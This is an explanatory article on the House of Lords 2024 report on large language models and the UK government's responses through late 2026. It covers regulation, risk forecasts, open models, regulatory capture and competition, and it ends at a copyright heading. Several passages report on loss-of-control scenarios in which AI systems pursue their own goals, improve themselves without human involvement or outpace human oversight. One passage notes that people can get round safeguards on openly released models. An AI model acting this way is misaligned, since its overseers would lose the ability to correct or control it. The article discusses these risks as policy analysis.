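# The House of Lords report "Large language models and generative AI" (2024)

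## The inquiry, the report and what the government accepted

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024 as HL Paper 54. The report is about how the United Kingdom should respond to AI systems that generate text, images and computer code. The Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the committee, which had thirteen members from the UK's unelected upper chamber. The committee backed the government's general approach to AI, but thought that ministers had drifted during 2023 towards a narrow concern with AI safety. It wanted more attention to competition, computing power, copyright and near-term harms.

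The House of Lords appoints this select committee in each session of Parliament to examine the media, digital and creative industries. Select committees take evidence, question ministers and publish recommendations, but they cannot compel a government to act on them. By convention, ministers reply in writing, and the committee's summary for general readers, UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), gives the deadline as two months.

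### The inquiry and its subject

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to *Large language models*, UK Parliament's official list of the inquiry's documents. Its remit, as given on UK Parliament's inquiry page, covered the next one to three years. The committee chose three years for the report, so its forecasts run to February 2027.

Members questioned 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written submissions. They also met smaller firms at roundtables and visited Google and UCL Business, the commercial arm of University College London. Michael Wooldridge, professor of computer science at Oxford, served as specialist adviser. He also held a post at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, which gave evidence to the inquiry. To manage the conflict of interest, he agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry and to stay out of policy work on its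 core topics while it ran.

Many witnesses had financial interests at stake. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI gave oral evidence. So did the Publishers Association and the information company RELX, which speak for owners of material that AI developers want for training. The committee acknowledged at paragraph 30 that such interests had partly shaped the arguments it heard about how developers should release their models.

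The committee chose large language models (LLMs) as a fairly contained case within generative AI. To build an LLM, a developer collects a very large body of text, often by crawling the web, and trains the model to predict sequences by adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Further training on narrower data, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to particular tasks. A model that predicts sequences well enough can write, summarise, translate and code. It can also produce fluent but false answers, called hallucinations, because the model is designed to produce plausible text rather than verified text.

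The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and offers access on its own terms. Open access models have published parameters, and sometimes published code and training data, so that others can run and change them. Many releases fall between the two. The committee avoided the more familiar term "open source" because people disagree about what it means in AI.

### The Goldilocks problem

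The government already had a policy when the inquiry began. In 2021 it had published a ten-year National AI Strategy, and in March 2023 it followed this with an AI White Paper on regulation. The White Paper created no new AI regulator. Existing regulators were to oversee AI in their own sectors, guided by five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
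- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no statutory force, although the government expected to later give regulators a legal duty to take account of them. Teams of officials, which the White Paper called central functions, would coordinate the regulators, assess risks across sectors and watch for new developments. Copyright, skills and compute (the hardware, software and infrastructure that AI needs) were outside the White Paper's scope. Business groups liked the flexibility. Critics, including the National Union of Journalists, thought the government was expecting too much of regulators and putting off hard decisions.

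The committee described the choice facing ministers as a "Goldilocks" problem of intervening neither too much nor too little when the future is hard to predict. Its example of too much intervention was the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which allowed early motorcars to travel only behind a person on foot carrying a red flag. Its example of too little was the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but which British drivers did not have to wear until 1983. These examples show that governments can err in either direction, but they are less useful for telling which error a government is currently making. The committee based that judgement on its reading of how policy had moved during 2023.

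The report contained 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations, with ten headline recommendations at the front. It asked the government to prepare for technological turbulence, guard against regulatory capture (the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern), treat the arguments over open and closed models with care, and shift its strategy back towards opportunity. It called for more computing power, more support for skills and university spinouts, and a study of whether the state should acquire its own language model. It also recommended a definitive settlement for copyright holders, faster work on immediate dangers, a review of catastrophic ones, and mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Finally, it recommended equipping the existing regulators properly and keeping to a proportionate British approach to regulation.

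### Agreement on a British path

The committee and the government largely agreed that the UK needed its own approach to regulation. The committee compared the European Union's AI Act, with its tiers of risk, the American preference for working through existing agencies, and China's security-first controls. It thought the UK could learn from each but saw no case for copying any of them. The UK lacks the EU's customer base, America's market power and China's political objectives, so rules that depend on those things would not work well there. In the government's formal response, Michelle Donelan (2024), the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, agreed that the UK needed a bespoke approach and should not delay action at home while waiting for international consensus.

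They also agreed that Parliament should not yet pass a major statute aimed solely at LLMs, though several witnesses had argued for legislation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wanted lawmakers to start early so that developers did not get a "free pass", and noted that the law already regulated technical fields such as medicine and aviation. The Glenlead Centre warned that without its own legislation the UK would become a "rule-taker", since businesses would comply with stricter rules from elsewhere. The software firm Mind Foundry, however, feared that strict, badly conceived rules would hamper opportunities. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries warned that quick rules might be poor and have a chilling effect, but that late ones would have to undo entrenched business models.

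In paragraph 187, the committee urged caution about legislating on large language models because the technology was too new, the uncertainties too high and the danger of stifling innovation too great. This conclusion did not cover wider AI legislation, which fell outside the inquiry, and the committee's own proposal for mandatory testing included powers to suspend a model's release, which would presumably need some basis in law. Donelan likewise declined to "rush to regulate" but expected every country eventually to place binding requirements on the most capable systems.

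### Ten regulators and 23 officials

To carry out the policy, existing regulators would need staff who understood AI. Stowell wrote to ten of them on 14 September 2023 to ask how prepared they were, and the committee compiled the following staffing figures, in full-time equivalents, from their replies.

| Regulator | AI governance specialists | Data and technical staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
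| Ofcom (communications) | 0 dedicated; related work draws on 20+ staff | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts | Recruiting |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | "A much larger number" on AI-related issues | Under review |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 data scientists | Wants data scientists; limited funding |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 3 AI specialists, 5 data scientists, 3 data engineers |
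| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology roles |
| Ofqual (qualifications) | 0 | A range of data experts | Under review |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 data scientists | None |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No separate figure | 75+ data scientists, 3 AI Lab staff | None |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists | Under review |
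| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists | 2 data scientists in 2024 |

Six of the ten regulators reported no dedicated AI governance staff. Two of the six, Ofcom and the competition authority, had sizeable technical teams, so the count overstates their weakness. Each regulator also described its staff in its own terms, so their answers are only roughly comparable. The equality regulator had the clearest gap. The committee expected it to face growing problems of bias in AI systems, yet it had no governance specialists or data scientists and too little money to pursue legal remedies.

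Regulators had problems besides staffing. They repeatedly told the committee that they lacked the expertise for technical audits, and some lacked the power to obtain information from developers. Their sanctions varied so much that the same fault in an LLM might have quite different consequences in different sectors. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that no regulator was directly responsible for problems such as accuracy and interpretability. The committee therefore recommended, at paragraph 201, giving the main regulators standardised powers to gather information and conduct audits, with sanctions strong enough to deter serious wrongdoing.

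The central functions were supposed to coordinate this arrangement across the UK's 90 or so regulators. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, the regulators who appeared before the committee did not seem to know what progress had been made in setting up these functions. Ofcom's director of strategy, Yih-Choung Teh, was unclear what "shape that will take". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told the committee that the teams had 23 staff, with ten evaluating risk and thirteen working on analysis, regulatory coordination and delivery. The committee called the pace inadequate and attributed it to the government's choice of priorities.

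Ministers responded with £10 million to prepare and train regulators. Split evenly among all 90, that would be about £110,000 each, roughly enough for one or two specialists for a year. Donelan conceded that the money was no "fix all" and promised further guidance and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. She also said the government was exploring ways to give regulators more freedom over pay when recruiting specialists. The response supported much of the committee's complaint about the central functions. The government had set up the risk assessment team first, and in April 2024 it still listed the formal structures for coordinating regulators among its "next steps".

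### Who answers for a faulty model

A hospital or bank may use a product that one company has built on another company's model. If the product causes harm, the fault could lie with the original developer, the firm that adapted the model, or the organisation using it. The Alan Turing Institute called this the problem of "many hands".

Witnesses tended to assign responsibility to parties other than themselves. Microsoft argued that developers could not mitigate risks in the many downstream uses they would know little about. Zoë Webster of BT, which deploys such systems, worried about being accountable for a model without knowing what data the developer had used or how it had tested the result, and said this was limiting adoption. Rob Sherman of Meta thought there had to be responsibility at every level of the chain. John McDermid, an expert in safety-critical systems at the University of York,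 said that in aviation, liability ultimately rests with the manufacturer unless the customer has made an error, such as faulty maintenance. He did not think the comparison with LLMs was exact, but considered the technology far too complex for liability to pass to the user.

The regulators also disagreed about how far their powers reached. The Information Commissioner's Office and the equality regulator believed they could act along the whole chain, while Ofcom concentrated on downstream services. The committee concluded at paragraph 209 that developers bear some responsibility, since misuse is foreseeable and customers know little about the underlying model. It could not say how far that responsibility extends, and asked the government to refer the question to the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales.

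Donelan described the accountability problem at least as strongly as the committee had. The government's early findings were that the supply chain does not allocate accountability in a way that reduces risk effectively. Businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks that arose during a model's development and that they could not understand or mitigate, and existing law could make it hard to hold developers to account. The government's response was more modest. It was consulting legal experts and promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but it made no commitment to involve the Law Commission.

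### From rejection to partial agreement

DSIT's first public reaction was hostile. "We do not accept this", a spokesperson said in comments published in LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out*. On 6 February 2024, four days after the report's publication, Donelan released the government's response to its White Paper consultation and then appeared before the committee. Stowell asked why the department had rejected findings that had so much in common with its own document. Donelan replied that there was "a lot of commonality" but that the two did not align perfectly, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). She firmly disputed that the government had put safety ahead of innovation.

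The formal response is dated 17 April, about two weeks after the deadline, and Parliament published it on 2 May. Stowell (2024) replied that day and was pleased to find more common ground than the first media comment had suggested. She was much more critical on copyright and also pressed for stronger safeguards against regulatory capture. In a reply of 16 May, Donelan (2024) defended the government's record on both issues and announced no major changes.

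On 21 November 2024, the Lords debated a motion to "take note" of the report. Labour had won the general election in July, so a different government responded. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Viscount Camrose, who had given evidence to the inquiry as AI minister, still held that existing regulators should do most of the regulating, and asked whether the new government agreed. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, largely agreed. He said sector regulators would keep their role, while new legislation would place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. He described this as closer to the American approach than to the European one and promised an extensive consultation.

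Stowell had also asked for an update on the regulators' readiness and the central support teams. Vallance pointed to a new Regulatory Innovation Office and trial schemes in nuclear energy and medical devices. He gave no figures for regulators' staff or funding and did not address liability.

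## Was the government too focused on catastrophic risk?

The committee's main criticism was that ministers had changed course during 2023. They began the year wanting Britain to build and adopt AI, and ended it mainly concerned with AI safety. At paragraph 72 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported this with a timeline:

- **29 March:** The government announces an expert taskforce to build British capabilities in foundation models, the broad class of AI models that includes LLMs.
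- **24 April:** The Foundation Model Taskforce receives £100 million, partly to "ensure sovereign capabilities" and encourage the adoption of safe models.
- **7 June:** The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announces a global summit on AI safety.
- **18 June:** DSIT names the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce.
- **7 July:** DSIT announces the end of the AI Council, which had given expert advice and promoted the use of AI since 2019.
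- **7 September:** The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce, with advisers from AI research and national security.
- **9 September:** The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closes.
- **1–2 November:** The UK holds the AI Safety Summit and turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's earlier work on public sector adoption and UK capabilities stays with policy officials in DSIT.

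The taskforce's purpose clearly changed, but the reasons the two advisory bodies closed are less clear. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the committee that the government needed to be more agile and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

### The argument over priorities

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thought AI safety was important but said the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel" of safety and security risks. In her view, earlier plans for skills, industry adoption and help for disrupted sectors were slipping. The Open Data Institute thought the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk that big technology firms had largely shaped.

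The critics' best argument was that a country with a weak AI industry cannot lead on safety for long. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, said that people often gain the skills most needed in AI safety by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that if the UK fell behind in developing AI, it would probably lose influence over international standards. Donelan unintentionally supported Draief's point in her letter of May 2024, when she promoted the institute's team by citing its experience at leading AI companies. This is a good reason to support industry and universities alongside safety research, but not to do less safety research.

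Hogarth defended the government's priorities. He saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and thought officials should deal with that before turning to the opportunities. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said the work was still balanced, though the public rhetoric had changed. The committee found some evidence of this balance in university research funding, AI fellowships, a programme to help businesses adopt AI and a £400,000 competition on fairness. Camrose accepted that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future.

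Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected instead that existing safeguards were ineffective because developers added them to finished systems rather than designing safe systems from the start. Nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which LLM developers could not do. The committee cited Russell's evidence at paragraph 77, when it questioned the growing focus on making "AI systems safe" when encouraging innovation was arguably harder. But Russell was calling for more ambitious safety work, so his evidence does little to show that the government cared too much about safety. The committee made better use of his point at paragraph 142, where it asked the institute to find ways of encouraging developers to build systems that are safe by design.

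### Spending and attention

Judging by its budgets, the government did not put safety before everything else. Camrose told the committee that the AI Safety Institute would receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, including £100 million across 2023–24 and 2024–25. Donelan said in her formal response that the government had committed £1.5 billion to compute in 2023 alone, which is fifteen times the institute's two-year allocation. Some of that was for a general scientific supercomputer, but the £800 million intended for AI research was still eight times the institute's allocation.

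The institute's first budget was also smaller than its prominence suggested. It had £35.5 million for 2023–24, but about 87% was for capital spending, which left less than £5 million for running costs, including salaries. By April 2024 it had 30 technical experts, and Donelan called this the largest technical team of its kind in the world.

The regulators' funding gives more support to the committee's argument. The government expected regulators to handle most of the everyday harms, but offered them £10 million to prepare for AI, a tenth of the institute's two-year allocation. But the institute did not work only on catastrophes. Donelan said its first evaluations would cover misuse, loss of control and harms to society.

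In paragraph 81, the committee asked ministers to "recalibrate" their "political rhetoric and attention", publish more prominent updates on the National AI Strategy and prioritise funding for responsible innovation. Its complaint was therefore mostly about attention, and Camrose partly conceded it in his remark about tone. The government's spending is much harder to reconcile with the claim that high-stakes safety had taken over its AI policy as a whole.

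### Near-term and catastrophic harm

To compare dangers, the committee borrowed a scale from the government's National Risk Register.

| Level | Cost to the economy | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
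| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected the most immediate security harms to be minor to moderate over the three years to February 2027. It thought LLMs would mainly make existing crimes cheaper and easier, and it gave a "reasonable worst case" for each of four areas. For cyber security, this was a higher rate of infection in critical public services or national infrastructure. For terrorism, it was a rise in attacks attributable to generated propaganda or instructions. For synthetic child sexual abuse material, it was that the material would become widespread enough to overwhelm the police. For disinformation, it was long-term disagreement within a country about whether an election result was valid.

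Cost was central to these forecasts. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election. He thought private individuals could now generate comparable material for $1,000. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said that LLMs made attackers more efficient and lowered barriers to entry, but had so far given them no major new capability.

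The scale suits some of these harms better than others. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which predates modern LLMs, cost the National Health Service £92 million and so counts as "limited". A disputed election or widespread abuse imagery may cause immense harm without a countable number of deaths or a clear cost. The committee dealt with bias and discrimination separately for a similar reason, noting that their effects depend heavily on context. It warned that firms had commercial reasons to adopt LLMs before adequate safeguards existed.

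The committee judged catastrophic harm "not likely within three years" but would not rule it out. It considered three routes among the most plausible: a model might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, enable much more destructive cyberattacks, or fail suddenly after an operator connected it to critical infrastructure. Most witnesses thought such events less likely in that period, but the next generation of models and the spread of open ones added uncertainty.

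The committee defined the threshold inconsistently. Paragraph 130 describes catastrophic impacts as deaths, casualties "and/or" financial damage above £10 billion, so a very costly cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The forecast in paragraph 140 refers to thousands of UK deaths *and* tens of billions in damage, so an event could meet the paragraph 130 definition without proving the forecast wrong.

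McLean also told the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic AI risk, as there are for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and their warning signs. The lack of agreed indicators also weakens the committee's own forecast, because it is difficult to be confident that an event is three years away without knowing what signs to expect beforehand.

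### Existential risk and the word "exaggerated"

The committee treated existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, separately from the scale. In its baseline scenario, people gradually build extremely capable AI into military, political and economic systems and then lose control of it. They might hand over decisions to systems they no longer understand, or the systems might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

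Witnesses disagreed about how seriously to take existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said existing capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require. Russell agreed that LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but called them "a piece of the puzzle". They still could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that fixing such shortcomings would take more than 20 years. Some industry surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while other respondents thought it unlikely.

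The committee concluded from this evidence that existential harm was almost certain not to occur within three years and highly likely not to occur within ten. It described the overall likelihood as "non-zero" and a "remote chance". It hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew, but said the government still had a duty to monitor every possibility (paragraph 155).

The committee was blunter in the executive summary, where it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers. As a judgement on existential concern in general, this goes further than paragraphs 149 to 155 support, although several witnesses thought the subject was a distraction and "exaggerated" would fairly describe claims that extinction was imminent. Those paragraphs describe the threat as "highly disputed" and cite an estimate of more than seven billion deaths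 in an extinction event caused by disease. Even a remote chance of harm on that scale could justify considerable public effort, but the committee gave no percentage to help readers judge how much.

The new government was more cautious about taking sides. In the November 2024 debate on the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's findings, Lord Vallance said that experts "hotly debated" the question. He cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who had dismissed fears of catastrophic risk as ridiculous, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted governments to confront the risk.

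### Mandatory tests and recall powers

Although the committee criticised the government's focus on catastrophic risk, it wanted tougher controls on dangerous models than the government did. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in June 2023 to give the UK early access to their models, but the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on such promises in the long term. OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 had shown that the people who made an agreement could suddenly no longer be in charge. Camrose also acknowledged that there were no testing agreements with Chinese firms.

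At paragraph 219 the committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, which would gain powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a model's release, order its recall and tell websites to take it down. The committee admitted that it would be hard to decide which models to cover. Size, cost and computing power are easy to measure but are imperfect guides to danger. Capability is probably the best criterion but the hardest to assess. Recall would also have limits, because nobody can retrieve every copy of a model once its parameters are public.

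The committee could consistently make these demands while saying that ministers talked too much about catastrophe, because ministers had also prepared too little for it. The government had held a summit and founded an institute, but it had no agreed warning signs and no clear power to stop a dangerous release. There is still some tension in the committee's position, because it wanted the institute to produce warning indicators, design safety tests, track open models and study harms to society, all of which would have made AI safety a larger part of government policy.

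Donelan replied that legislation should wait until "understanding of risk has matured". She said voluntary measures would help in the meantime, but acknowledged that intense competition between AI companies meant the government had to watch closely whether the companies complied. She also described a risk register that covered both immediate and catastrophic dangers. Her case for waiting was reasonable, since badly designed tests could burden developers without making anyone safer. But much of the understanding she was waiting for had to come from testing the companies' models, and the companies could withdraw their cooperation. The institute could not compel them to take part, and Donelan stressed in her May letter that it "is not a regulator".

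### The institute and the missing AI bill

Labour initially promised to change this. In the 2024 debate Vallance said the planned AI bill would also put the institute on a statutory footing. But he did not go as far as the committee. When asked about mandatory testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one" and pointed to the access the institute had already gained under it. That week the institute had published its pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

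In 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, a name closer to the national security priorities Hogarth had described. It remains a research organisation inside DSIT. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

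The promised bill has not appeared. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree how far new rules should go or which risks they should address. In September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) noted that the UK had also not signed a Finland-led declaration supporting human control and mandatory checks before release.

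On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. His proposals are in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

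- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and will offer its expertise to other countries. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not state how much of this the institute will receive.

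These measures still depend on AI developers' cooperation. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but this is different from testing or recalling AI models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law.

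This reverses the position, shared by the committee and the previous government, that Britain should not delay action at home while it waited for consensus abroad. The committee expected national rules to diverge in the short to medium term, which still looks likely. In September, hours before Burnham called for global standards at the United Nations, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist efforts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

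### The forecasts in late 2026

The committee's forecast that LLMs would make existing attacks easier has held up. An attack in November forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was not finished. He also said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If Burnham's account is right, events have come close to the committee's worst case for cyber security.

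The committee's view of more autonomous AI has held up less well. Its list of threats at paragraph 113 included "loss of control", where a capable system pursues objectives of its own. In early 2024 the committee judged that AI agents able to improve themselves and carry out sophisticated attacks semi-autonomously did not yet exist. It also warned that sudden advances were possible, and that warning has proved more useful. The Straits Times quotes the institute's view that the prospect of AI improving itself unaided "has come a lot closer in recent months".

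The forecast about catastrophe has nevertheless held so far. By early December 2026, no AI incident had come close to causing 1,000 deaths in the UK, and the forecast has only two months left. But AI is now closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, and the National Cyber Security Centre has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

The three-year forecast on existential risk will almost certainly prove correct too, but this is a weak test, because someone who thought the danger grave and ten years away would have made the same prediction. The ten-year forecast runs to early 2034, and the grounds for it have weakened. The institute's directors set out their concerns in a letter to Burnham, reporting that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. The letter was published on the day of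 his appearance (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes this passage.

The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence", as quoted by The Straits Times, that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Russell had told the committee much the same about safeguards three years earlier. The letter does not estimate the chance of extinction and cannot disprove the ten-year forecast, but it does make the committee's hope that concern would fade look misplaced. Even in 2024, the committee's own evidence did not justify a word as strong as "exaggerated".

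## Market concentration, open models and copyright

The committee doubted warnings of existential risk partly because of who it thought was making them. According to Hansard, Stowell described "quite a significant power struggle" over AI at the end of the Lords debate in November 2024. She said members had to notice where each warning came from, or they might have ended up supporting a concentration of power. On open models, lobbying and copyright, the committee likewise worried that a few developers might gain too much control over AI and the material it learns from.

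### What openness offers

Supporters of open access models argued that the models let more people use, inspect and improve the technology. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai described a "virtuous circle" of wider experimentation. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, said openness improved transparency and let outside developers make improvements.

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which had released its image model openly, was more concerned about competition. He said limited action in the past had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, recalled that open-source software had once helped Google compete with Microsoft. He thought big technology firms now wanted closed ecosystems "because they do not want to be disrupted".

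Google's history only partly supports Lawrence. Open software helped the company challenge Microsoft, but Google then came to dominate search. Open models are also much cheaper to adapt than to build. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted at paragraph 143 that developers could train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. Its example, Koala, was a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, so Meta had already paid for most of the work. The research group Epoch estimated that within three years a state-of-the-art model could cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop. Smaller firms can therefore have good open models only while a few rich developers keep releasing them.

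### Why a release is hard to undo

Google DeepMind told the committee that people can get round the safeguards on any openly available model, and that the spread of its capabilities "is irreversible". Google and Microsoft said they generally supported open technologies but wanted more guardrails for powerful LLMs. Both companies sell access to closed models, so tighter rules for open ones would suit them commercially, but they were right that a developer cannot withdraw a published model. No central registry shows where a released model came from, and the Royal Academy of Engineering noted that many models would sit on servers overseas, where British regulators would struggle to act.

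Viscount Camrose said the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if it could freeze them in their current state, but he feared that the next generation would help malicious users. His view implies that openness is acceptable up to some level of capability, but deciding on that level is hard. The committee noted that closed models have security problems too, since hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might leak them, and a market with only closed models would have single points of failure.

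At paragraph 41, the committee asked the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective, without favouring open or closed models, and to avoid rules that would stifle low-risk open developers. It thought Britain would gain most from a mixture of both kinds of model. Of the UK's roughly 3,170 AI companies, 60% were micro-businesses and only 4% were large, so few could build a leading model but many could adapt one.

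The committee said in paragraph 148 that a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, standardise their documentation, and review when developers could safely publish code, parameters and training data. The plan was sensible, but tracking was its weakest part, because research on embedding identifying features in models was at an early stage and anyone planning to misuse a model would have good reason to remove those features. Donelan largely agreed and promised that any future rules would be "nuanced, targeted" and designed to limit harm to open-source work.

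The committee also forecast, at paragraph 20, that open models would multiply but were unlikely to outclass the best closed models within three years across a range of benchmarks. The forecast has held so far, with two months left. The strongest open models in late 2026 come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. The committee had said that America's lead might not last, but in its proposals for open models it gave little attention to the possibility that the main suppliers would be Chinese. British competition policy has little influence over whether those companies keep publishing their models. The short gap also limits how much protection closed release can give, since a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may be openly available within months.

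### Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

The committee thought companies could capture regulation without anyone intending it. Officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on a small group of industry experts, adopt their assumptions and write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Industry influence already seemed to be growing. Big technology firms were reportedly funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the rival AI Alliance, which favoured open science.

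Some of the strongest warnings came from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, said governments must not let large AI businesses use "speculative claims of AI risk" to form a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant firms would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Lawrence also saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

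This evidence showed that AI companies had the motive and opportunity to capture policy, but the committee did not identify a British decision that they had captured. A company's commercial interest also does not make its warnings false. Otherwise the committee would have had to dismiss Andreessen Horowitz's evidence too, since the firm's start-ups stood to gain from lighter rules. The committee's proposal for mandatory safety tests could favour large companies, which can most easily afford to comply. The committee recognised this in paragraph 220 and said the tests must not create undue barriers, particularly for open developers.

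To reduce the danger of regulatory capture, the committee proposed training officials, consulting publicly on technical standards, and measuring how new policies and standards affected competition. It also recommended "red teaming", in which people attack a proposal to expose its weaknesses.

The committee examined potential conflicts of interest involving Ian Hogarth, who led the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute. He and his investment platform had invested substantial sums in businesses connected with the policy area he was to lead. DSIT said he had agreed to measures including selling personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee questioned him in public and spoke privately to the department's most senior official. It stated that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and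 the later changes in government policy (paragraph 54).

The committee complained that the government had published too little about the measures and had set no deadline for confirming that they were complete. It recommended giving the public more information about such measures for prominent AI roles, including a statement within six months of each appointment confirming that they were in place.

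Donelan answered that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts, which the department managed through an agreed process. In a letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) said that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests". She argued that even an unfounded impression of closeness between officials and technology leaders could damage public trust. By November DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, which Stowell welcomed. This met part of the committee's request on transparency, but not its proposal for wider checks on policymaking.

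### Leaving competition to the CMA

On competition, Donelan relied on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which would enforce it. The bill would let the CMA act where it found that firms had "substantial and entrenched market power". In her reply of 16 May, she added that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation.

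The CMA's new powers were useful but did not meet the committee's request. Stowell wanted officials to consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed an AI policy, before any company became dominant. The powers would apply once a firm's position was entrenched, which is difficult to establish in a young market.

Parliament passed the bill in May 2024, and Lord Vallance told the Lords that its digital measures would take effect by January 2025. The CMA made its first designation under them in October 2025, finding that Google had "strategic market status" in general search. The decision covered the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant.

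Search also matters to the copyright dispute. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the committee that publishers could not always tell whether a company's web crawler was collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training. Publishers depend on search for much of their revenue, so they hesitated to block the largest firms' crawlers. A company that dominates search can therefore obtain training material that publishers might refuse to a smaller AI developer.

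### Using work without permission

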